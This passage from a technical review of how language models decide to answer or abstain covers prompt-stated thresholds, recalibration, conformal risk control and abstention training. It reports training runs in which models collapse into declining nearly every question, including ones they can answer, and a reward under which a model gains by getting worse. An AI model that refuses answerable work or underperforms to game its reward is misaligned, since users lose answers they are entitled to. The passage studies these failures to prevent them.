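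Lean also limits which answers a loop can release. Mathematicians have translated only a tiny part of the research literature into Lean, so a model may need to formalize a long chain of known results before it can prove a new one. If the model can't do this, a loop that accepts only Lean proofs will abstain even when the informal proof is correct.

### Questions without an outside check

Many everyday questions have no document, test or formal statement to check an answer against. No database records why a friend stopped calling or which of two job offers somebody will enjoy more. Other questions, such as when a private person's birthday is, have a definite answer that nobody has published.

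Some answers are partly checkable. A system can look up the train times and opening hours in a travel plan, but not whether the traveler will like the museum. It makes sense to check the factual claims, treat the museum recommendation as advice, and tell the user which parts the system checked. If no outside evidence supports or contradicts a factual claim, the system has to rely on the model's own confidence or abstain.

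## Setting the threshold for releasing an answer

Someone must choose a threshold before a confidence score can be used to decide whether to release an answer. The payoff rule determines this threshold, which is 75%, for example, when the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one. The developer can put the threshold in the prompt for the model to apply, or have the surrounding program compare the score with it.

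### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Putting the threshold in the prompt is easier, because the developer then needs no scores or labelled answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models obey a threshold set this way. Following a proposal by Kalai and colleagues, Moon instructed the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below t, and told it that a right answer would score 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. This scoring is equivalent to the payoff rule, because subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t), or −λ, for a wrong answer.

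The main tests used four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of post-training, making 12 versions in total. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 lost points, between 0.23 and 1.08 per question. Answering nothing would have scored zero.

Moon then added one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates on 500 short factual questions:

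| Threshold in the prompt | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should never make a model answer more often.

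The stricter threshold also had little effect on four other open models, raising abstention by at most 3.4 points. They abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the line, so a lack of room to rise, which might explain the flat result at 93%, is unlikely to explain theirs. Changes of wording had much larger effects. At the 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a request for a short reply produced 9%. An instruction to say "I don't know" when the model didn't know, with no threshold, produced 55%.

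Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model with a fixed estimate of its chances of being right can't sensibly decline a question at a 50% threshold and answer it at 90%. Without the extra line, the 12 models made at least one such reversal on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version of OLMo 3 did so on 40.1%. The experiment couldn't rule out that the number in the prompt changed the models' estimates.

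The models may have had no usable estimate to compare with the threshold, so Moon supplied one. Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, gave a probability that the answer was correct, stated the rule and asked whether to release the answer. Given a probability of 80%, a model should release the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average response was 0.037. Some models gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt posed the same choice without a question or answer. The larger Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 even with its own answer in the prompt, but a stricter threshold changed its ordinary abstention rate by only 3.4 points.

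These models are all open and have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, so the findings may not carry over to stronger ones. Even within that range there was an exception: OLMo 2 32B gained 0.33 points per question at 75%. Moon also quotes results from Kalai and colleagues' follow-up paper for four frontier models of 2025, which answered SimpleQA questions with the threshold in the prompt. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough:

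| Model | Points per question at 75% | Points per question at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

At a 90% threshold, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so one error cancels nine correct answers. A model that gets 30% of questions right and 15% wrong averages −1.05 points per question, which is worse than the 0 it would score by answering nothing.

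If the prompt states the penalty instead of the threshold, the model has to work out the threshold itself. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty, λ, in the prompt from 0.1 to 100, so the best threshold ranged from 9% to 99%. On Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, models such as Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

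### How confidence affects the decision

A model's decision to abstain can depend strongly on its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions as multiple choice, first with four possible answers and then with a fifth option for abstaining. They measured its confidence in the first round and used it to predict abstentions in the second. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty or any other factor they tried. GPT-4o behaved as if it had a soft threshold near 77%, abstaining half the time at that level of confidence and more often below it.

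The researchers then changed the confidence directly, in Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between the model's hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted it while the model answered new ones. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting, while accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. By those figures, about half of the extra answers were right, so the low-confidence setting had withheld many right answers.

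Here too, the model abstained more often when the prompt stated a higher threshold. The prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently and then compare it with the threshold. But GPT-4o followed the threshold only loosely. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%, where it should nearly always have answered. The same prompt hardly worked on Gemma, and the researchers tried 20 paraphrases before choosing one that worked.

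Kumaran and colleagues spelled out the comparison as a procedure and made abstaining a numbered option, which may be why the threshold had more effect than in Moon's tests, though the models and questions also differed. With either approach, a developer can't tell in advance how changing the threshold in the prompt from 75% to 90% will affect coverage.

### Turning a score into a probability

If the threshold is applied outside the model, making it stricter can't raise coverage. But the formula for t requires a probability, and many confidence scores are poor estimates of the probability that an answer is correct. Wang and colleagues used λ/(1 + λ) as the threshold for the confidence that models stated on Humanity's Last Exam. At penalties of 10 and above, this improved the average score of all ten models in their main comparison, but all ten still scored below zero. Gemini 3 Flash, for example,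 stated an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

The repair, called recalibration, is to fit a curve from scores to probabilities, using answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Logistic fitting assumes that the curve is S-shaped:

P(right) = σ(a × score + b)

As with probes, σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the fitting procedure finds the values of a and b that best match the marks. The method needs few labelled answers because it estimates only two numbers, but it is inaccurate if the true relationship has another shape.

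Temperature scaling, a related method, divides the model's log-probabilities by a single constant before converting them back to probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues found that a constant of 4.1 worked best for GPT-4o. If the model puts 99% on one of four options and splits the rest evenly, this constant lowers the 99% to 57%.

Isotonic fitting assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of being right. It sorts the labelled answers by score, and wherever a higher-scoring group did worse than the one below it, it merges the two. Suppose someone has marked 500 answers, 100 in each band of scores:

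| Raw score | Right answers out of 100 | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 30 | 30% |
| 60–70% | 50 | 47% |
| 70–80% | 44 | 47% |
| 80–90% | 70 | 70% |
| 90–100% | 82 | 82% |

The second and third bands are out of order, so the fit merges them and assigns both a probability of 47%. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the threshold is 75%, and using the raw scores would release the whole 80–90% band. Of those 100 answers, 70 are correct and 30 are wrong, which gains 70 points and loses 90. Using the fitted probabilities would withhold them, because their fitted probability is below the threshold.

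Moon used isotonic fitting on P(True), the self-check in which a model judges whether its own answer is true. The program released the model's best guess if the fitted probability exceeded t. The table compares this with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 small models, with scores in points per 100 questions:

| Threshold | Coverage with the line | Coverage with external threshold | Score with the line | Score with external threshold |
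|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 5 | 18 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | −5 | 1 |

The models could answer 47 of every 100 questions, so a perfect filter would have scored 47 at every threshold. The external threshold was clearly better at 50%. At 75% the difference may be due to chance, and at 90% changing the marks on about three replies per model would erase it. Most of the gain at 50% probably came from answering more questions rather than choosing them better. When both methods answered the same number of questions, Moon found no clear difference in accuracy.

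The external threshold also had an advantage in this test that a real product lacks, because the labelled answers came from the same set of questions. When Moon fitted the curve on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it at 75% to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the system answered 29% of the questions and lost 26 points per 100, while the "I abstain" line gained 2. Only about half of the released answers can have been right. A curve fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA, but this did less harm. At 50% it gained 28 points per 100 questions, 21 more than the line, and at 75% there was no clear difference.

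The choice of labelled questions changes only the threshold, not how the self-check ranks the answers. The two sets of questions differ in topic, difficulty and how well known their subjects are, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences moved the threshold.

A small number of labels can be enough if they are the right kind. In a separate test on OLMo 3, with the threshold at 75%, the external method scored below zero with 100 labelled answers and above zero with 200. Using all 2,540 improved the score only a little more. The raw self-check, with no fitting, lost 0.89 points per question. Models can also learn to follow a stated threshold through training, which is the subject of the next section.

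### Limiting wrong answers among all questions

A developer may not know what a wrong answer costs, but may have a limit in mind, such as wrong answers to no more than 10% of questions. Conformal methods choose a threshold that meets such a limit without treating the score as a probability. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, scored each answer by how many of the model's other samples agreed with it. Their procedure works with any score:

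1. Collect n questions of the kind the system will face, with known answers.
2. Have the model answer each question, and record the score and whether the answer is right.
3. For each possible threshold, count W, the number of wrong answers it would release.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which (W + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than the limit, α.

Here is the calculation for nine questions and a limit of 20%. Each row gives the result if the system releases its answer and every answer above it.

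| Score | Answer | W | (W + 1)/10 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Right | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.91 | Right | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.88 | Wrong | 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.84 | Right | 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.80 | Right | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.71 | Wrong | 2 | 30% | 33% |
| 0.66 | Right | 2 | 30% | 29% |
| 0.52 | Wrong | 3 | 40% | 38% |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 4 | 50% | 44% |

The lowest threshold that passes releases the top five answers, so the system will answer a new question if its score is above 0.71.

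The extra 1 in the formula counts the new question as if the system will get it wrong. If the new question is of the same kind as the other nine, every order of the ten questions is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability. The new question is then equally likely to be any one of the ten, so the chance that the system releases a wrong answer to it is at most 20%.

The guarantee holds however bad the score is, because a useless score only leads to more abstention. It also applies to errors that the model repeats with full confidence, since they count towards W like any others and push the threshold up. Coverage is not guaranteed, however. With a limit of 1%, the formula withholds every answer unless there are at least 99 labelled questions, even if the model gets all of them right.

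Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Gemini Pro and found that it kept the hallucination rate within the set limits. It abstained much less often than methods based on token probabilities on a set of questions with long answers, and about as often on TriviaQA, which has short answers.

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of labelled questions that the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too low. This guarantees only that the true rate of wrong answers will reach or exceed double the limit in at most half of cases. Being confident about the particular set used requires a wider margin. With 1,000 labelled questions, a standard formula for 95% confidence adds 3.9 percentage points to the observed rate, while the average guarantee adds at most 0.1.

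### Limiting risk

The 20% limit in the example applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. That share is coverage times risk, c × r. If a system answers a quarter of the questions, a 10% limit on this share allows 40% of its answers to be wrong. Users mostly care about the answers they get, so they are likely to read "at most 10% wrong" as a limit on risk.

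Published methods differ in which error rate they limit. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that translates plain instructions into formal logic and returns a translation only if a threshold set for a "joint risk" budget allows it. COIN and LEC, two methods that *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) reviews, instead aim to limit the error rate among accepted answers. Work of both kinds uses the name "conformal risk control", so readers can't tell from the name which error rate is limited.

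Risk is harder to limit than W because it can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered. W never falls, so once one threshold fails, all lower ones fail too. But in the table, risk is 33% with three answers released, 20% with five and 33% again with six. A developer who wants a risk of at most 20% might choose the lowest threshold that passes, which releases five answers. That threshold may pass only because of a lucky run of right answers just above it.

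*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which LEC, which chooses the most permissive passing threshold, exceeds its risk limit. The paper's method starts from a strict threshold already shown to be safe on separate labelled answers, and relaxes it only slightly. Suppose the strict threshold gives 50% coverage and a risk of 4%, against a limit of 10%. Its safety margin is 0.5 × (10% − 4%), or 3%. With 1,000 further labelled answers, the less cautious of the paper's two formulas lets the threshold move past at most 33 more answers, which adds about three points of coverage. The guarantee still holds only on average over possible sets of labels.

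The other main approach uses a confidence bound. For each threshold, the developer counts the labelled answers it would release and how many of them are wrong. The Clopper-Pearson formula then gives the highest true risk at which so few errors would occur at least 5% of the time. The threshold passes if that risk is within the limit. For a limit of 10%, a threshold passes if it releases 29 answers with no errors, or 103 answers with five errors, an observed risk of 4.9%. With more labelled answers, a threshold could pass with an observed risk closer to 10%.

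However good the score, a weak model has to abstain often to meet a strict limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum. If a share μ of the model's answers are wrong and the risk limit is α, then

abstention rate ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

In the running example, where 400 of 1,000 candidates are wrong, the system must withhold at least a third of all candidates to meet a 10% limit, even with a perfect checker. The same paper applies the formula to finding names in text. A 72-billion-parameter model erred 24% of the time and had to abstain on at least 15.6% of cases. A 3-billion-parameter model erred 42% of the time and had to abstain on at least 35.6%.

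A system can meet a 10% risk limit while releasing answers that a 90% threshold would withhold, because the limit applies to the average risk of the released answers. If a system releases 500 answers that each have a 98% chance of being right and 200 that each have a 70% chance, its expected risk is exactly 10%, yet a 90% threshold would withhold the 200. A developer who can quantify the harm of an error should therefore use the payoff threshold, and keep the risk limit for cases where someone requires a particular error rate.

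### When the questions change

Every guarantee so far depends on new questions resembling the labelled ones. In the running example, harder questions with the same checker doubled the number of wrong answers released, from 80 to 160 per 1,000, which is enough to exceed a 10% limit.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured the effect with three small models on ARC-Challenge. They used the Clopper-Pearson bound to set thresholds for a risk limit of 10%, with a 5% chance of exceeding it. The labelled questions were split equally among easy, medium and hard. When half of the test questions were hard, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. Sorting questions by the model's own confidence had built part of the effect into the test, so the researchers repeated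 it using another model's confidence to define difficulty. The three models then exceeded the limit in 31–39% of trials.

Even when the mix of questions stayed the same, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 11% of trials instead of 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to having only about 586 labelled questions. The threshold search may also contribute, because it tries 100 thresholds on the same answers and keeps the most permissive one that passes. Trying so many makes it more likely that an overly permissive threshold passes by chance.

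A single threshold is too strict for easy questions and too lax for hard ones. Giving each level of difficulty its own threshold largely fixes this. In the original test with more hard questions, separate thresholds kept Qwen and Llama within the limit in every trial. Gemma-3-4B, whose scores ranked answers poorly, still exceeded the limit in 11% of trials, down from 15%.

Guaranteeing that all groups stay within the limit at once requires a stricter test. Salem and colleagues arrange the groups as a tree, with all questions at the top, then subjects, then levels of difficulty within each subject. They divide the 5% chance of failure equally among the groups, so in a tree of five groups each gets 1%. A group then needs at least 44 answers without an error to pass, instead of 29. The system tries a new question in its narrowest group first. If the score misses that group's threshold, or the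 group has no valid threshold, the system moves up to the next group. The threshold for that broader group is set using only labelled questions that the narrower groups left unanswered, because it will be applied only to such questions.

On the ordinary mix of questions, Qwen and Llama stayed within the limit in all 500 trials with this method. Coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. For Qwen, the method gives up about 320 right answers per 1,000 questions to avoid about 51 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than about six right ones do good. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set, the models answered almost no questions.

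Separate thresholds help when the mix of known groups changes, but changing the prompt can also shift the scores, even when the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with one prompt, then switched to one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Risk rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. A more formal wording raised risk only from 7.3% to 7.8%. Setting a new threshold for the reasoning prompt brought risk down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

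Other changes make the system abstain more often than necessary. With a threshold set using labels from MMLU-Pro, Llama answered 28.8% of the ARC-Challenge questions and the other two models answered none. Llama answered 69.5% when the labels came from ARC-Challenge. This failure is safer than the first but may be harder to notice, because users who see many abstentions will assume the questions are difficult.

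New labels fix the problem in both cases. With 25 labelled questions from ARC-Challenge alone, Llama still couldn't answer anything, because 25 answers are too few to pass even if all are correct. It answered 27.7% of the questions with 50 labels, 55.9% with 100, and 70.4% with 500. The labels also have to be accurate. Flipping 10% of Qwen's labels at random cut its coverage from 84.9% to 8.5%, because it made many confident, correct answers look like errors. A lenient grader that marked wrong answers as right would have the opposite effect, and the risk would rise without anyone noticing.

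Some researchers set the threshold using labelled questions and offer no formal guarantee. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) does this, and cites a change in the questions as one reason a guarantee might not hold. If a product's users keep asking new kinds of questions, someone has to keep grading recent answers, probably a few hundred at a time, and reset the threshold whenever the questions, the prompt or the model changes.

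## Training a model to abstain, compared with filtering its answers

A filter can only accept or reject answers the model has already written, whereas abstention training changes what the model writes. Developers can train the model on examples of abstention, or have it attempt questions and reward it for abstaining at the right times.

### Learning from examples

R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, is an early method of training a model to abstain. The developer asks the model a set of training questions and marks its answers. The developer then trains it on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it did not. In use, "unsure" counts as an abstention. Some later versions replace the answer itself. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question 256 times and trained it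 to reply "I don't know" to the questions it got wrong every time.

Such labels tend to make a model too cautious. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, compared them with a method called Verify, which trains a model to check itself in writing. Each training example has five parts:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A stronger model writes a related question that tests this answer.
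3. The first model answers the related question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the related question and answer in view.
5. The stronger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise with an abstention.

Suppose a model is asked which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics and answers Chicago. The related question might be when Chicago hosted the Games. If the model replies that Chicago never has, and then changes its original answer to St. Louis, the example ends in an abstention, even though St. Louis is correct.

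Training normally makes a model more likely to write everything in its examples, which here would include "Chicago". Altinisik and colleagues therefore didn't train the model to write the parts with false statements, but kept them visible as context. After training, the model writes the whole check itself before it replies. The researchers' employer, the Qatar Computing Research Institute, also used the method in its language model Fanar 2.0.

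These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, on TriviaQA:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| "I don't know" labels | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| Sampling several answers and comparing them | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| Verify | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |

Verify loses 2.3 points of right answers but avoids 12 points of wrong ones. Using the labels avoids another 3.1 points of wrong answers but loses another 10.4 points of right ones, so it is better only if one wrong answer does more harm than about 3.4 right answers do good. Verify's advantage over sampling is small, and it nearly vanished on HotpotQA, a set of questions the model hadn't trained on, where 56% of the answers were right with either method. Verify's main saving is that it needs one longer response instead of several separate ones.

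Training examples made for one model can fail with another. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples that Gemma-2-9B had produced, it abstained on only 0.3% of questions. They suspect that each family of models represents its uncertainty differently. Part of the explanation may be simpler, since the examples record what Gemma didn't know rather than what Qwen didn't know.

### Rewarding abstention

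Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model learns from its own current answers. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model writes a group of responses to each question, perhaps eight, and a grader gives each response a reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

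If a right answer earns 1 and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1, training on a group with no right answers does not favor abstaining. Wei and colleagues found that this reward soon drove abstention almost to zero. Their method, TruthRL, gives an abstention 0 instead, which is the payoff rule with a penalty of 1. An abstention then has a positive advantage when the other responses in its group are wrong and a negative one when they are right.

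The table shows averages over four sets of questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| R-Tuning, with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

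Without documents, R-Tuning and TruthRL each answered about half of the questions, but 63% of R-Tuning's answers were wrong, compared with 40% of TruthRL's. TruthRL still gave fewer right answers than the model trained with the two-way reward. With documents, it gave 7.8 percentage points fewer right answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones.

TruthRL's penalty of 1 suits only products where a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Mohamadi and colleagues, whose cautious and bold models formed the cascade described earlier, trained a separate model for each penalty. They call this Reinforced Hesitation. On hard MATH problems, Qwen3.5-4B gave these results:

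| Training penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removes nearly half of the wrong answers and lowers the share of right answers by only one point. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 loses about seven right answers for every error avoided, which is worthwhile only when the penalty in use is above about 7.

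Keeping several models is inconvenient, so the researchers also trained one model with a penalty that varied from question to question and appeared in the prompt. This model abstained more when the penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. A model trained with the average penalty of 3.6 on every question did slightly better. The model trained with varying penalties had apparently learned to mostly ignore them.

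### How training collapses

When Mohamadi and colleagues set the penalty to 20 on logic puzzles, the model stopped answering. At a penalty of 10, it nearly stopped too, declining 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training. By step 300, it declined 10% of the easy puzzles but still declined over 95% of the hard ones.

The opposite failure also occurs. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewarded right answers with 1, wrong ones with 0 and abstentions with a fixed amount in between. Qwen3-8B got about three quarters of the mathematics problems right, and its abstention rate stayed near 0%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got only 19% right, and its abstention rate rose to 100% during training when the abstention reward was 0.5 or more.

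These responses are sensible for many questions. With a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, a model should decline any problem it has less than a 50% chance of getting right, and for Llama that was most of them. But Llama also stopped answering the problems it could solve.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen and why training may not repair it. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question rather than abstaining, and q the chance that its answer would be right. Training changes the log-odds of answering, v, at a rate of

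a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the bracket is the average payoff from answering. The second is an anchor of strength β, which developers add to keep the model close to its starting point, v₀. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers one time in 10,000. Once a model has almost stopped answering, the reward and the anchor therefore have little effect on how often it answers.

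This matters because the questions share the model's parameters. If answering everything loses points on average, training pushes the model towards abstaining in general, even on questions it has a good chance of getting right. That wouldn't happen if the model learned about each question separately. In the running example, with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, answering everything loses points when the penalty exceeds 1.5.

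Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. On 500 held-out questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. The model was still right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer, so it had kept its ability to answer them. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at almost 100%.

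A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed collapsed for roughly 6,000 more, and then recovered. A developer could easily stop training before the recovery without noticing the collapse, because the average reward rises towards zero as a model gives up answering, which looks like progress.

Zeng and colleagues' own remedy, UCPO, calculates the advantages of answers and abstentions separately. Right and wrong answers compete only with each other. An abstention gets the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

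γ = W/(U + W) × (1 − U) − R/(R + W) × U

where R, W and U are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. With two right, four wrong and two abstaining out of eight, γ is 0.42 and training encourages abstention. With two right, one wrong and five abstaining, γ is −0.35 and training discourages it. This kept Llama from giving up, and the accuracy of its answers to mathematics problems rose from 19% to 28%. But the formula contains no penalty for a wrong answer, so a developer can't tell what balance of harm and benefit the finished model suits.

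### How training erases the threshold

Changing the reward for abstaining did not reliably control how often models abstained when Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it with TruthRL in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and set the reward for abstaining to −0.5, 0 or 0.5. These values correspond to confidence thresholds for answering of 25%, 50% and 75%. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B answered 79%, 78% and 77% of the questions, respectively. On PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered more questions as the threshold rose, from 38% to 43% to 46%.

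In a separate series of runs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered nearly every question when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Coverage dropped sharply at −0.9, and higher rewards made little further difference. Yet a reward of −0.9 should make a model decline only questions it has less than a 5% chance of answering correctly.

The explanation lies in the formula for the advantage. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, work through a group that contains only two different rewards. If a share ρ of the responses gets the higher reward, H, and the rest get the lower one, L, then

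group mean = ρH + (1 − ρ)L

standard deviation = (H − L) × √(ρ(1 − ρ))

A response with the higher reward is (1 − ρ)(H − L) above the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels H − L, and so does the same step for the lower reward:

advantage of the higher reward = √((1 − ρ)/ρ)

advantage of the lower reward = −√(ρ/(1 − ρ))

The size of the penalty has disappeared. Here is the result for a group of six abstentions and two wrong answers, with the penalty set by the payoff rule:

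| Threshold | Reward for a wrong answer | Abstention, with division | Wrong answer, with division | Abstention, without division | Wrong answer, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 90% | −9 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 2.25 | −6.75 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the model the same training signal at both thresholds, unless a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training. If all the responses in a group have the same reward, there is no signal. The division also explains the sudden drop in Zhang and colleagues' runs, because as soon as abstaining earns slightly more than a wrong answer, it inflates the small difference to the same size as a large one.

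Che and colleagues derive a related result for a model that has nearly stopped answering, so that each group contains at most one answer. In a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty set for wrong answers. The effective penalty is therefore 1, which makes the threshold for answering 50%. A developer who wanted a 90% threshold would be training the model to answer questions it has, for example, a 60% chance of getting right.

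He and colleagues' method, RLEC, puts the threshold in the prompt and leaves out the division. That creates a new problem, because the penalty is 9 at a threshold of 90% and 99 at 99%, so a few questions with strict thresholds can dominate training. They therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, which gives

- (1 − t)^b for a right answer
- −t(1 − t)^(b − 1) for a wrong answer
- 0 for an abstention

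Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining; it only reduces the influence of strict thresholds. The exponent b starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1. At 0, the penalties are at full size and the model can learn to tell thresholds apart. At 1, no penalty exceeds 1.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt went from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. The threshold had little effect with TruthRL or with an earlier attempt to train with thresholds in the prompt. It also had no effect with RLEC when the researchers put the division back or fixed b at 1. When they fixed b at 0, the abstention rate swung sharply during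 training.

RLEC seems to reduce the model's accuracy only slightly. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training for accuracy. But setting a threshold in the prompt doesn't guarantee that level of accuracy. At a threshold of 90%, accuracy averaged 81%, which would lose points under the matching penalty of 9. The shortfall was concentrated in questions about obscure facts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy met every threshold tested, whereas on SimpleQA Verified it fell short by an average of 38 percentage points. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, fell short by 37 points on SimpleQA Verified.

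### Better answers or better abstentions

Che and colleagues suggest another way to avoid collapse, which is to keep abstention out of training. The model has to answer every question and report a confidence, c, and a program applies the threshold later. Their reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards accurate confidence, and α rewards being right. The second reward is necessary because a model could otherwise gain by getting worse. If α is 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports this accurately earns 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% earns 1. Any α above 1 removes the temptation. With α at 2, the same small Qwen model that had collapsed went from 47% to about 80% coverage on questions it could mostly answer, with a simple probe reading its confidence.

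If the decision can stay outside the model, it is worth asking what training the model to abstain adds. Zhang and colleagues answer this by comparing methods at matched coverage and splitting the risk into two parts. Let r₀ be the share of wrong answers before any abstention. Then, at coverage c,

r = r₀/c − A − (1 − c)/c × D

A measures how much training improves the model's answers. It is the number of wrong answers that training corrects, minus the number of right answers it spoils, as a share of the questions answered. D measures how well the trained model withholds answers. It is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong.

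In the running example, the original model gets 40% of its answers wrong, and 320 of the 380 candidates the checker withholds are wrong, so D is 84%. A filter doesn't change any answers, so A is zero, and the formula gives the same risk as before, 12.9% at 62% coverage. If training also corrected 31 of the 80 released errors, A would be 5% and the risk would fall to 7.9%, without any improvement in choosing which answers to withhold.

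The researchers measured both parts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model answered questions without documents from Natural Questions (real search queries), PopQA and TriviaQA. These are averages over the nine combinations, with every filter set to TruthRL's coverage:

| Method | Better answering (A) | Better withholding (D) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 5.1% | 84.3% |
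| Unchanged model, filtered by mean token score | 0% | 59.5% |
| Unchanged model, filtered by P(True) | 0% | 74.8% |
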